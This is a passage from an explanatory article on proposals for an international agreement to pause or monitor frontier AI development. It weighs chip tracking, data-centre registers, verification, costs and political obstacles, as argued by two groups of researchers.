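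Automated checks that pass only suspected violations to a human inspector would reduce the intrusion. The research ban would also protect privacy in one way. If algorithms kept improving without limit, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

Under the agreement, the world would also give up useful new models, chip companies and their investors would lose money, and the United States would surrender its lead. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller has little reason to accept such losses.

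Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold AI at a fixed level indefinitely, since chips and algorithms keep improving. Verification could have the more modest aim of monitoring the most advanced models, so that countries had time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. This would be cheaper and less intrusive than a halt lasting decades. But Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against however much warning people get.

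Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the biggest obstacle is a lack of political support. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so neither government has much reason to go first. Both would also worry about false accusations. If members of an agreement could disrupt one another's data centres on suspicion, a false accusation like the one against Iraq in 2003 could start a war. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, and only then demanding that a cluster pause its work.

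A register of data centres could also be used as a list of targets. Iran fears that revealing where its uranium is would create the same risk. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite this risk, but each could retaliate if attacked.

Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. Chip tracking is a good early step because every chip sold without a record adds to the stock that somebody would later have to find. Tracking could be useful even without the ban. The United States already has restrictions on selling chips to more than a dozen countries, and it might be able to allow some of the sales it now blocks if it could check how buyers were using the chips.
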